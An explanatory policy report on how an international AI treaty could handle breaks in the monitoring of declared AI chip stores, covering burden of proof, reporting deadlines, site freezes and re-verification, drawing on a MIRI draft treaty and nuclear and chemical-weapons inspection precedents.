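# Treaty rules on burden of proof and cure periods after an AI chip custody break

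## What a custody break is and what draft AI treaty text says about it

Several proposals for an international limit on AI development would have governments keep their most powerful AI chips in declared buildings, where inspectors would count them, seal them and train cameras on them. A custody break is a period in which that monitoring failed, so that nobody can show from the record where the chips were, or that the chips there now are the ones the inspectors counted. An agreement needs rules on who reports the failure, who recounts the chips, and which side the doubt counts against if the facts stay unclear (the burden of proof). It may also give the government concerned a fixed time to correct the problem, called a cure period, before further consequences follow.

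No treaty known to be in force has rules for AI chip custody breaks, and current diplomacy is some way from producing one. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is due to meet by November. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two governments might set up a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents, but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. This section therefore uses treaty text drafted by researchers.

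### Why chips would sit in declared buildings

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which perform an enormous number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). To find out whether a rival is training such a model, a government can therefore track the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) based a draft treaty on this reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

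Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, or 989 trillion half-precision operations a second. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, would have to go into a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Limiting the number of sites would make the chips easier to inspect, and easier for other states to disable if the host (the state on whose territory they sit) kept breaking the agreement. Chips that reliably reported their own location would make much of this unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues expect versions fit for use between rival states to take another two to five years.

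*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors locate AI chips at one point in time and then make sure they stay monitored. In the low-technology version, which MIRI's *Summary* of the study describes as possible almost immediately, inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras.

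The arrangement makes a daily recount unnecessary. A register lists the chips by type, quantity and serial number. A seal on the door of a storage bay shows whether anyone has opened it since an inspector closed it, and camera footage shows who came and went. Together they provide what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item is still the same item and that nobody has moved or altered it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, relies on the same tools. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

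A chip count in January supports a declaration in June only through the custody record in between, so a gap in March weakens every later declaration until someone recounts the chips. The recount can establish that the right chips are there now, but not what they did in March, because a chip that was removed for a week and returned still has the same serial number.

### One broken seal and nine missing days

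In a hypothetical case, a host stores 2,048 H100-equivalents in four sealed bays of 512. On a routine visit, inspectors find the seal on one bay broken and nine days of camera footage missing. The seals on the other three bays are intact and show no sign of tampering, so only the 512 H100-equivalents in the bay with the broken seal are in doubt.

Three different conclusions are easily confused at this point. The first is that the inspectorate, the technical body that checks declarations and seals, cannot verify that the chips stayed where they were. This conclusion is about evidence, and it is true as soon as the inspectors see the seal and the gap. The second is that the host broke a procedural duty. This one is about conduct, so it requires a duty in the agreement and something the host did or failed to do, such as noticing on the first day that the cameras were down and telling nobody.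 The third and most serious is that someone diverted the chips, meaning that they left the monitored store or were used for something the agreement forbids. A nine-day gap is as compatible with a failed hard disk and a careless technician as it is with diversion.

Any of the three can hold without the others. If a flood knocks out the cameras and the host reports it to the inspectorate within the hour, the inspectors cannot verify, but the host has done nothing wrong and every chip may still be in place. If the host moves a rack to another bay without the required notice while the cameras are working, it has broken a duty, but the inspectors know where the chips are. If a thief swaps chips for dummies and forges the seal well enough to avoid detection, chips have been diverted, but the inspectors make no finding of any kind.

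If an agreement treats every gap in custody as a diversion, governments will be accused of cheating because a camera failed, and they will then resist having cameras. But if an unexplained gap has no consequences, cutting the camera's cable becomes the easiest way to cheat.

### What 512 chips could do

How much a nine-day gap matters depends on what the chips could have computed during it and on where the agreement sets its limits. The MIRI draft sets three limits. A state must report any training run above 10²² FLOP in advance and get approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10²³ FLOP, the draft bans post-training, which here covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans all training. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same thresholds. For scale, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese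 model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They also call many of the draft's numbers guesses that need further study.

The missing bay's 512 chips can each perform 989 trillion operations a second, for a total of about 5.06 × 10¹⁷. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 4.4 × 10²² FLOP at peak. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so at an assumed 40 per cent utilisation the figure falls to about 1.75 × 10²² FLOP a day.

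The peak figure of 4.4 × 10²² FLOP a day for 512 chips is calculated at half precision, a 16-bit number format, but an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit format. The draft's counting rule uses the half-precision equivalent or the total operations in the format actually used, whichever is higher, so the extra operations count in full. When Scher and colleagues estimate how long a cluster needs to reach their thresholds, they assume the 8-bit format and 50 per cent utilisation, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. Those settings also give 4.4 × 10²² FLOP a day for 512 chips, so the figure is better read as what a skilled operator might manage than as a theoretical maximum.

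The times below are arithmetic from these two rates.

| Limit in the MIRI draft | FLOP | At 1.75 × 10²² a day | At 4.4 × 10²² a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and approval of a training run | 10²² | 14 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Ban on post-training | 10²³ | 5.7 days | 2.3 days |
| Ban on all training | 10²⁴ | 57 days | 23 days |

Over nine days the bay could have produced roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP at the lower rate and 3.9 × 10²³ at the higher. Both figures exceed the post-training limit but are well below the level at which all training is banned. The post-training limit matters here because the weights of many large models are already public, and anyone with 512 chips could start improving one. Scher and colleagues set that limit because they think it infeasible to stop people using such models but feasible to stop large modifications.

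These totals assume that the chips were returned. If they were removed during the gap and never returned, the nine days are only the period in which they could have been removed, and they could continue computing after the cameras are working again. After 57 days at the lower rate, the chips from the missing bay could have completed a training run that the draft forbids outright.

Setting up 512 chips at another site takes servers, networking and power. At the 700 watts per chip that Scher and colleagues give, the chips alone would draw about 360 kilowatts, which is not much to notice from outside. They rate electricity monitoring as useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips but of no value at 1,000, and satellite imagery as somewhat useful at 1,000 but of no use at 100. To find a cluster of 512, outsiders would depend mostly on informers, supply-chain records and surveillance of the black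 market. A thief could also split the chips into 32 lots of 16, each just within the size that the draft allows outside declared facilities. The draft forbids splitting chips up to evade the rule, but inspectors can't enforce that until they find the chips.

### The timetable in the MIRI draft

The draft has an inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, under a political council, the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Several of the draft's articles are relevant to a custody break, although none uses that term.

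Article V requires each state to file a register of its chip clusters, with their location, chip types and quantities, serial numbers where available, and the interconnects between chips. The state must provide an accurate update at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international. The inspectorate has to approve the transfer and may send people to observe it. In an emergency, the state may move chips first and notify the inspectorate and the council as soon as practicable.

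The 90 days between register updates is long compared with the times in the table. If 512 chips left the day after an update, training on them could pass the threshold for the ban on all training more than a month before the next update was due. The register provides a baseline for counting chips, but protection between updates has to come from the seals and cameras, which have failed in a custody break.

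Article V also counts broken chips as working until the inspectorate has coordinated the certification of their destruction. A host that attributes a shortfall to a fire that ruined 40 chips must therefore still account for all 40. This is the closest the draft comes to assigning the burden of proof for a missing chip, and it puts that burden on the host. However, the rule covers only whether a chip still works, not where it was during a custody break.

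Once another state becomes suspicious, Articles X and XI set the pace. A state that raises a concern can expect an acknowledgement within 36 hours and a clarification within 5 days. If that does not settle the matter it may turn to the council, including with a request for a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected site on credible information. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's calling the inspection, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. But the council can call one only by consensus, so either of its two founding members can block an inspection of its own territory. (In *Article III* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that presents MIRI's case, a majority is enough.)

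This is fast for arms control. Scher and colleagues halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's 10-day clarification deadline. But a state that waits the full 5 days and obtains access 24 hours later has used 6 days, even if the council decides instantly. At the lower rate, the missing chips need 5.7 days to cross the post-training limit. The draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, so the process could take longer than 6 days.

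A challenge inspection may not be necessary at the declared store, because declared facilities must be open to physical inspection under the draft, and Article VII requires the host to accept continuous on-site verification of how its chips are used. Challenge inspections matter more for places where the chips might have gone.

### What the draft leaves out

The draft's most obvious omission is a duty to report a broken seal. Article VII's list of verification methods includes in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use but not seals, though the list is open-ended and the inspectorate could add them. A state must report and halt any training run it discovers above the thresholds, and it must give notice if it moves chips in an emergency. It has no comparable duty when its cameras stop working. If it believes its chips are all in place, it can file the same register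 as last time and regard it as accurate.

Privately owned data centres add a further difficulty because the operator will usually know about a failure before the government does. In a VOA interview about the planned US–China incident channel, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents. A treaty duty to report broken seals would need the same systems.

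The draft obliges the host to grant access within 24 hours, but Article X has no rule on what follows a refusal, either. The council may respond to a violation with extra monitoring, surrender of hardware or a call for sanctions, but it must first determine that there was a violation, and the draft does not treat refusal as evidence of anything beyond the refusal itself. A host can also stall without refusing, because it has to approve the members of the inspection team. Scher and colleagues attach a consequence to withheld access only in Article IV, which covers training data rather than storage bays. A state that fails to give inspectors sufficient access to that data can lose permission for the training run.

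This matters more because Article XII lets a state take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort, on credible evidence that another state is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Each state judges for itself whether 512 missing chips and a locked gate amount to credible evidence. Article II adds an assumption that unauthorised AI development in breach of the limits aims at superintelligence. The assumption concerns purpose, so someone would still have to show that the development took place, which is the fact in dispute after a custody break.

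The draft also has no cure period. Instead, it requires activity to stop until the problem is fixed. Under Article VI, a chip factory that inspectors cannot track must halt production until the inspectorate declares the tracking acceptable. Article VII, paragraph 3, is the closest the draft comes to a rule on inability to verify. If the inspectorate judges that its methods cannot give sufficient assurance that hardware is not in prohibited use, the host must power the hardware off, and inspectors then verify continually that it stays off.

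That paragraph usefully attaches a consequence to missing assurance without requiring proof of bad faith, so the inspectorate can act on the least accusatory of the three conclusions. It would work well for a running data centre whose monitoring had become unreliable. It achieves little for the sealed bay, because chips in storage are already off and a power-off order has no effect on chips that have left the building. It also sets no time limit, so a host could remain under a power-off order for a year without the draft treating its position as any worse than on the first day.

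Some of these omissions have reasonable explanations. Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail to annexes, and they point to nuclear practice, where the IAEA and each country settle inspection arrangements in separate agreements. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. A duty to report broken seals would fit in an annex, and the inspectorate could probably write one into its own protocols. A rule on refusal is harder to add that way, because it shifts risk from one government to another and each council member can veto the inspectorate's decisions.

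### Other proposals

Some related work goes further on particular points, though Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is of limited help because it focuses on verification and self-reporting and sets enforcement aside. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes registering every high-performance AI chip at manufacture and keeping a tamper-proof central record of its ownership, transfers and location. Certified third parties would audit the facilities and could review usage logs, access records and physical protections such as tamper-proof enclosures. An investigator would start with these sources after a custody break. The door-access log may cover the nine days that the cameras missed, but if it has the same gap, the audit will leave the same doubt and someone will still have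 to bear it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for several linked institutions, has the clearest rule on who is responsible for a missing chip. If someone diverts a state-of-the-art chip, the latest holder in the chain of custody is responsible. This is meant to give each company in the chain a strong incentive to detect and discourage diversion. The proposal also includes random audits of the register, which it argues would probably be enough because a data centre capable of a frontier training run needs so many chips. That argument is weaker under the MIRI thresholds, where 512 chips can break the post-training ban in under a week.

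The last-holder rule would be simple to apply to the broken seal, because the register shows clearly who held the chips last. But the rule takes effect only once chips have been diverted, and in a custody break nobody knows whether they have been. To cover custody breaks, it would have to make the last holder answerable for the unexplained gap itself. That would make it a rule on the burden of proof, which is a much greater commitment to ask of a government.

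## Reporting a break and freezing the site

If the host in the broken-seal case had reported the failure on the first day, the inspectors could have started counting chips that week. The MIRI draft does not require such a report, so a drafter would have to add the duty. Nuclear and chemical arms control both have reporting duties whose wording would work for chips with few changes.

### Which events the host must report

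Paragraph 68 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, requires a state to make a special report "without delay" in two situations. The first is an unusual incident that leads the state to believe that there is or may have been a loss of nuclear material above an agreed limit. The second is an unexpected change in containment that makes unauthorised removal of the material possible. Neither requires proof that material is missing. Under a similar rule for chips, a broken seal on a storage bay would qualify as a change in containment even if no one had yet counted the chips.

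For a lost camera feed, the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closer model. Under Part III, paragraph 14 of its Verification Annex, if an event "occurs or may occur" at a facility with monitoring instruments that may affect the monitoring system, the state must immediately notify the technical secretariat of the OPCW, the organisation that administers the convention. The words "may occur" are useful because they also cover planned work, so a host that intends to cut the power to a building has to give notice beforehand.

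Failed counts need more care. *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), gives anyone licensed to hold a gram or more of plutonium or certain uranium isotopes one hour from discovery to report a loss, theft or attempted theft to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule exempts inventory differences, which makes sense for powders and liquids because two measurements of the same stock rarely agree exactly. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so measurement noise can't explain a count of 511 against a register of 512. A clerical error still could, and a drafter might reasonably allow one recount within a day before the duty to report applies.

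The remaining event is an unapproved move. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice of a planned transfer, but a host that learns a contractor has moved a rack without telling anyone should have to report that too. For international shipments, a significant delay in transit can also call for a special report under paragraph 97 of INFCIRC/153. A lorry of chips that arrives two days late would raise the same suspicion.

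A drafter may want to set a minimum quantity for reporting losses, as the nuclear rule does. Setting it at 16 H100-equivalents, the amount the MIRI draft lets owners keep outside declared facilities, would let a host lose 15 H100s a week without reporting anything. INFCIRC/153's export rules address a similar problem by adding up successive shipments to the same country over three months, and a chip agreement could add up losses the same way. A broken seal should be reported whatever the quantity, because nobody yet knows how many chips are missing.

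### Who reports

INFCIRC/153 and the Chemical Weapons Convention both place the duty to report on the state, so the state must make sure operators report to it. The United States does this through domestic law. eCFR's *Special reports* requires operators of facilities under IAEA safeguards to telephone the NRC immediately about a loss above specified limits or an unexpected change in containment. This requirement closely follows paragraph 68 of INFCIRC/153.

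The agreement also has to settle whose knowledge of a break starts the treaty deadline. If the deadline runs only from when a ministry learns of the break, a company that keeps quiet for a week gives its government an excuse to act a week late. It would be better to treat the host as knowing about the break as soon as the operator does. It is harsh to hold a government responsible for a private firm's silence, but the host, unlike the inspectorate, can license and fine the firm.

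Sometimes the inspectorate will notice a problem first because its own live feed has stopped. In that case, paragraph 16 of the same part of the chemical annex requires the OPCW secretariat to determine immediately whether the cause was faulty equipment or activity at the facility, and to tell the state as soon as it detects the problem. A chip agreement should still require the host to report, because the host has people on site who can look at the door, and reporting would commit it to an account before the inspectors arrive.

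### Notice duties for chips in US bills

American legislators have proposed something similar for AI chips, but as export control. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Representative Huizenga, 2025) would require a company licensed to export advanced chips to tell the Commerce Department if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. Tampering includes attempts to disable or spoof the chip's location check. A July 2025 draft substitute on the House Rules Committee's website would require licence holders to "promptly report" the same things, but that provision does not set a deadline in hours.

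The bill had not become law as of the latest reports, from July 2026. A House committee approved a version 42 to 0 on 26 March (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). According to a news report carried by the Office of Senator Banks on 15 July (*Tech*, 2026), the bill was expected to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, whose own passage was uncertain. The wording was also still changing. An amendment that Huizenga submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June opens with a study of possible security mechanisms, so the notice duty may not survive in its 2025 form.

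Even if it does, the duty would fit a custody break poorly. It binds the exporter, who may have sold the chips years earlier and may never see the building that houses them, and the report goes to one government rather than to an international inspectorate. An unexplained camera failure is also not credible information of tampering. The bill's definition of tampering is still worth borrowing because it covers failed attempts.

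The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would instead reward whistleblowers who provide credible information about illegal exports. The Senate passed it in May 2026 (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), but it still needed House approval. Rewards could reveal cases that an operator is hiding, which no duty on the operator can reliably do, but whistleblowers choose when to report.

### When the clock starts and how long it runs

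A reporting deadline can run from the event, its discovery or its confirmation. A deadline that runs from the event is strict on a host that could not have known about it, for instance when a thief has replaced a seal with a good forgery. Running it from confirmation is much too generous, because a host can delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. The American one-hour rule runs from discovery, and a companion rule in the eCFR on security events applies as soon as there is "reason to believe" that someone has stolen or diverted material, or tried to.

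Discovery is the best of the three, but a host that doesn't check its cameras for nine days can delay the start of the clock by nine days. The remedy is a separate duty to check every feed and seal on a fixed schedule, say daily, with a rule that the host counts as having discovered a visible failure no later than the next scheduled check. If an outage began on Monday afternoon, the clock would then start by Tuesday's scheduled check, even if nobody did the check.

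If a treaty requires a report "without delay", a state that reports after four days can argue that it needed four days to be sure. A fixed deadline is easier to enforce, and the missing bay of 512 chips gives a rough idea of how long it can be. At the two rates used earlier for those chips, an hour of computing would use at most 2 per cent of the MIRI draft's post-training limit, and a day would use between 18 and 44 per cent. These figures assume the chips are already running somewhere else, so they overstate the danger in the first hours after a theft.

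Shortening the treaty deadline to one hour would gain little, because inspectors have to travel. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is designed for speed, allows up to 12 hours between their arrival in the country and their arrival at the site. A workable rule would require the operator to notify the government within one hour and the government to notify the inspectorate within 12 hours of discovery, though both figures are drafting suggestions. The host would have time to check whether a technician has simply unplugged something, but not enough to complete a large training run.

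The main argument against short deadlines is the risk of false alarms. If each of the IAEA's 1,400 or so cameras lost its feed once every two years (an illustrative assumption), the agency would receive about 700 reports a year, or nearly two a day. An inspectorate that sent a team to investigate every report would exhaust its staff and frustrate host countries, and it might start to ignore reports.

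Making the response depend on what is left of the record would help, whereas longer deadlines would not reduce the number of failures. If one camera fails while a second covers the same door and the seal is intact, continuity of knowledge survives and an automatic message to the inspectorate is enough. If the seal and the cameras on one bay have both failed, nothing else covers the gap and inspectors should visit the site.

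### The first notice and the full report

A host that has to explain a failure before reporting it will report late. The first notice should therefore contain only what someone on site can establish in a few hours:

- which bay, seals and cameras are affected, and how many chips the register lists there
- when the record was last good, and when and how somebody noticed the failure
- what the host has done to keep the site as it was, and whom the inspectors should call

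The notice also needs a channel that still works after the failure, since the power cut that stops the cameras may also take down the network. Under the American rule, if the NRC's emergency notification system is unavailable, the licensee must telephone or use any other method that gets the report to the NRC within the hour.

The full report, perhaps three days later, should give the cause as far as the host knows it and include door-access logs, power readings, repair records, the names of everyone who entered and a list of serial numbers. INFCIRC/153 sets similar rules for nuclear material. Operating records must describe what the operator did to find the cause and size of an accidental loss, and the state must keep its records for at least five years and clarify any report when the IAEA asks. The state may correct ordinary accounting reports later. A chip agreement should also let the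 host correct its first notice, because a host that fears being held to its first guess will say as little as possible.

### What must stay untouched

Inspectors learn from the report that a gap exists, but they may be unable to investigate it if evidence is destroyed before they arrive. The person most likely to destroy it is an honest technician who replaces the failed disk, throws the old one away and fits a new seal.

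The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a standing freeze on declared weapons. Once a state declares its chemical weapons, Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex requires it to prevent them from leaving storage except for destruction. The state can continue maintenance, safety checks and guarding under OPCW monitoring, but it may not replace the weapons' contents or casings or alter their original characteristics. Under a similar rule for chips, the host could keep the cooling on and put out a fire, but it could not swap circuit boards, reinstall firmware or remove a rack for repair.

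The freeze has to cover the evidence as well as the chips. That means the broken seal, the camera and its storage, and any log that might show what happened during the gap. Many computer systems overwrite old logs automatically, so the host would have to turn this off as soon as it discovered the break.

Preserving a broken camera as evidence conflicts with restoring monitoring. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex requires the state to work with the OPCW secretariat to restore the system and, if necessary, set up interim measures as soon as possible. For chips, the sensible interim measure is to install a second camera and seal beside the failed ones, which stay where they are. The host can do this under remote supervision if the inspectors are still a day away.

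Freezing the site also requires monitoring its exits. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must begin recording all vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors reach the country. The inspectors then take over the monitoring, using traffic logs, photographs and video, and may inspect departing vehicles within agreed limits. But personal passenger cars and people leaving on foot are exempt from inspection. That exemption would be a serious gap in a chip agreement, because a few chips fit in a rucksack. When the host itself has discovered the break, it should also start recording exits at once, without the 12-hour allowance.

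A freeze costs the owner almost nothing in a sealed store, where the chips are idle, but it could cost a great deal in a working data centre. There, it should cover only the affected bay and end when the inspectorate releases the site. The inspectorate also needs a deadline for arriving, because otherwise it could keep part of a competitor's data centre closed by delaying its visit.

### The Douma cylinders

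A report may be worth little when the host controls the evidence, as a case from Syria shows. An attack on Douma in April 2018 killed more than 40 people. In 2019, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, possibly chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Two gas cylinders were central to the inquiry. According to UN News' *Work still remains on destruction of Syria chemical weapons*, OPCW inspectors last examined them in November 2020. The inspectors had a mandate to take the cylinders to the organisation's headquarters in the Netherlands, but Syria said that they could not leave the country.

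Syria later told the OPCW that an Israeli missile attack had destroyed the cylinders at 23:40 on 8 June 2021, at a military site called al-Nasiriyah. Al-Bab's *Syria tells OPCW that Israel has destroyed the Douma cylinders* (2021) pointed out that, under Syria's arrangements with the OPCW, the cylinders should have been in storage at a different site about 60 kilometres away. The Arms Control Association's *Chlorine Cylinders Destroyed by Air Strike in Syria* reported that Israel denied involvement in the strike and that al-Nasiriyah had been under OPCW seal.

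Syria gave notice about a month after the strike. Al-Bab's *Syria falls silent over claim that Israel destroyed evidence in Douma* describes a single page reporting the loss. According to UN News, Syria first reported the attack and mentioned the cylinders only when the OPCW asked for more information. The OPCW wanted documentary evidence, but according to Al-Bab, Syria ignored follow-up letters of 25 August and 13 September. Ynet reported that at the UN Security Council, Britain accused Syria of failing to comply with OPCW requests and of interfering with evidence, and France objected to the unauthorised movement of the cylinders. Syria's ambassador complained that the OPCW had not condemned the attack.

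If Syria had met a 24-hour deadline, the OPCW would have heard about the missile strike on 9 June instead of in July. It could have asked to see the wreckage while it was fresh, which would have been of some use, but the cylinders would still have been gone. The most important event was the cylinders' move to al-Nasiriyah, which, if they were there at all, had happened in the seven months since the last inspection. A deadline that runs from the strike therefore starts too late, and even prompt notice of the move would have helped only if the OPCW could then have acted on it.

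The cylinders were evidence in an inquiry into a chemical attack rather than routine stock, and few hosts will have as much reason to obstruct as Syria did. Still, the case suggests the inspectorate should take physical possession of whatever it can carry. Removing 512 chips would cause a dispute, but the inspectorate can take the broken seal and the failed disk, and a chip agreement should give it that right in advance. For the chips, the practical equivalent of possession is a new seal and a camera that the inspectorate controls.

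### Late reports and prompt ones

Late reporting should be a breach in its own right, whatever happened to the chips. Proving a diversion may take months or be impossible, but proving that a report was late takes only two timestamps. If the agreement penalised only diversion, a host that had moved chips would lose nothing by waiting, and a careless host would have no reason to hurry. The penalty won't deter a government that has already decided to cheat, but if honest hosts report quickly, a long silence becomes a stronger sign of cheating.

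The penalty for late reporting should grow with the delay rather than apply in full as soon as the deadline passes, so that a host that is an hour late is still better off reporting than hoping nobody notices.

Prompt reporting should be rewarded, and INFCIRC/153 offers a modest precedent. Paragraph 81 lists the promptness of a state's reports among the criteria for how often and how intensively the IAEA carries out routine inspections. A chip agreement could likewise promise fewer routine visits to hosts that report on time. It could also promise no penalty when the cause of an alarm turns out to be a failed disk.

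Prompt notice should count in the host's favour when the council considers a procedural failure, but it should never excuse the host from a recount. Otherwise, a host could cut a cable, remove chips and get credit for reporting the outage within the hour. Repeated failures at one site should count against the host, however promptly it reports them. After a third failure in a year, for example, the inspectorate could require a second set of cameras at the host's expense.

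## Re-verification and special inspections

Once the host has reported the break and frozen the site, inspectors need to re-verify the chips in the affected bay, which means counting them again and checking their identities to find out which are still there. Later decisions about who must explain the gap will depend on the results, so a statement that inspectors saw nothing suspicious is not enough.

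### What the recount must deliver

Nuclear inspectors already report in a form that would suit chip inspections. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153, calls for a technical conclusion that states how much material is unaccounted for in a given area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. Inspectors can report this amount without having to say whether anyone cheated.

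For chips, the statement needs to give the numbers matched, missing and doubtful. A chip is matched if inspectors find it and confirm its identity against the register, missing if it is on the register but nobody can produce it, and doubtful if something is in the slot but inspectors cannot confirm that it is the registered chip. In the bay with the broken seal, the result might be 496 matched, 4 missing and 12 doubtful.

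The doubtful chips need a separate count, because treating them as matched could hide a swap, and treating them as missing would make a scratched label grounds for suspecting theft. If the identity check wrongly rejected 1% of genuine chips (an illustrative rate), about five of the 512 would look doubtful even if nobody had touched the bay.

If inspectors check only a sample, they should also say what it could have missed. Suppose someone has swapped 16 of the 512 chips for dummies. Inspectors who check 87 chips at random, and judge each one correctly, have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. If only one chip had been swapped, they would have to check 487 for the same chance of finding it. Checking every chip is therefore the sensible default for one bay. At an assumed five minutes a chip, this would take one team about 43 working hours.

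The host should see the statement in draft. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, gives an inspected state 48 hours to comment on the draft (CTBTO, 2023). The head of the secretariat then annexes the comments to the report. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may have their own observations attached, which would be useful if two of them read the same damaged serial number differently.

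### Special inspections by the IAEA

A special inspection goes beyond the routine schedule, or beyond the places and records that routine inspectors may see. Paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA two grounds for one: to verify what a state has told it in a special report, or because it considers the information it has, including the state's explanations, inadequate for its responsibilities. A custody break fits the first ground well, because a host that reports a broken seal gives the inspectors a reason to come without anyone having to allege anything.

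Under paragraph 77, the state and the IAEA must then consult "forthwith". After that the agency may make extra inspections, but it may get access to additional locations or information only "in agreement with the State". Under a chip agreement with the same wording, inspectors could fairly easily recount the chips in the damaged bay, because they would already have access to it. They would need the host's agreement to search a warehouse across town for missing chips.

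If the two sides disagree about access, the state can ask the IAEA's Board of Governors, its political body of member states, to consider the question. Either side can also take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator before either can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Another 30 days can pass before either can ask the president to appoint the tribunal's chair, bringing the delay to 60 days. At the lower rate used earlier, 512 missing chips would take 57 days to reach the compute threshold for the MIRI draft's ban on all training.

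Paragraph 18 deals with this delay. If the Board decides, on a report from the IAEA's Director General, that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nobody has diverted material, it can call on the state to take that action without delay, even while a dispute is pending. A chip agreement needs an equivalent, because a state could otherwise use its right to arbitrate to postpone verification. But the power depends on the Board reaching a decision, and inspectors still cannot enter if the host refuses them access.

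INFCIRC/153 sets no deadline in hours for re-verification or special inspections. The IAEA gives notice of a special inspection "as promptly as possible" after consultations. A routine inspection may be quicker, because the agency need give only 24 hours' notice for sealed stores of plutonium and can carry out some routine inspections unannounced. A chip treaty that classifies every recount as a special inspection might therefore delay recounts.

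The IAEA has seldom used its power to conduct special inspections. A Belfer Center article arguing for one in Syria counted two attempts. In 1992 inspectors checked plutonium experiments that Romania's former communist government had not reported, and the Director General presented the results within about four months of the request. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, published in January 1992, counted about half a dozen over the previous 20 years, or fewer than one every three years. That figure may include visits to declared material that attracted little attention.

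### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much tighter timetable. Article IX, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* reproduces, lets any member state request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the detailed procedure:

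1. The requesting state sends its concern to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, and the council has 12 hours to stop the inspection.
2. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches its point of entry into the country.
3. The host has 24 hours from the team's arrival to accept the perimeter that the requesting state drew around the site or to propose another. It must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of arrival.
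4. If they still disagree, they have another 72 hours to negotiate at the site, after which the host's perimeter stands. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving and take samples around the outside in the meantime.
5. The host must give access inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.
6. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more. The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base.

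Together, the 12 hours' notice and the 108 hours can give the host of an undeclared site five days between learning of an inspection and admitting inspectors. This delay is less damaging to chemical weapons inspections, because inspectors can look for residues in air, soil and effluent. A rack of chips leaves no residue and can easily be loaded onto a lorry within five days. A chip agreement that copied the 108 hours would therefore depend heavily on the exit monitoring described earlier.

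Inspectors can get into declared chemical sites faster. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of its arrival in the country, and for most declared facilities the briefing before access may take no more than three hours. Together these limits allow 27 hours, which is a more realistic model for a declared chip store. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, so distance should not be a serious obstacle.

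No state had requested a challenge inspection when Greengarden (2020) called the idea "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The timetable, though carefully drafted, is therefore untested. Some officials and analysts had worried that the power would lose its deterrent effect if nobody used it. The possibility of an inspection may still have discouraged some cheating, but that is hard to show.

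### Who has to say yes

The authorisation rules differ most in what happens when council members hesitate.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of all council members vote to stop it | At least 30 council members must vote in favour | All council members must agree |
| Time for the decision | 12 hours | 96 hours | No limit |
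| Can the host vote? | No | No | Yes, if it is on the council |
| Next deadline | Access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country | Team arrives within six days of the request | Access within 24 hours of the council's call |

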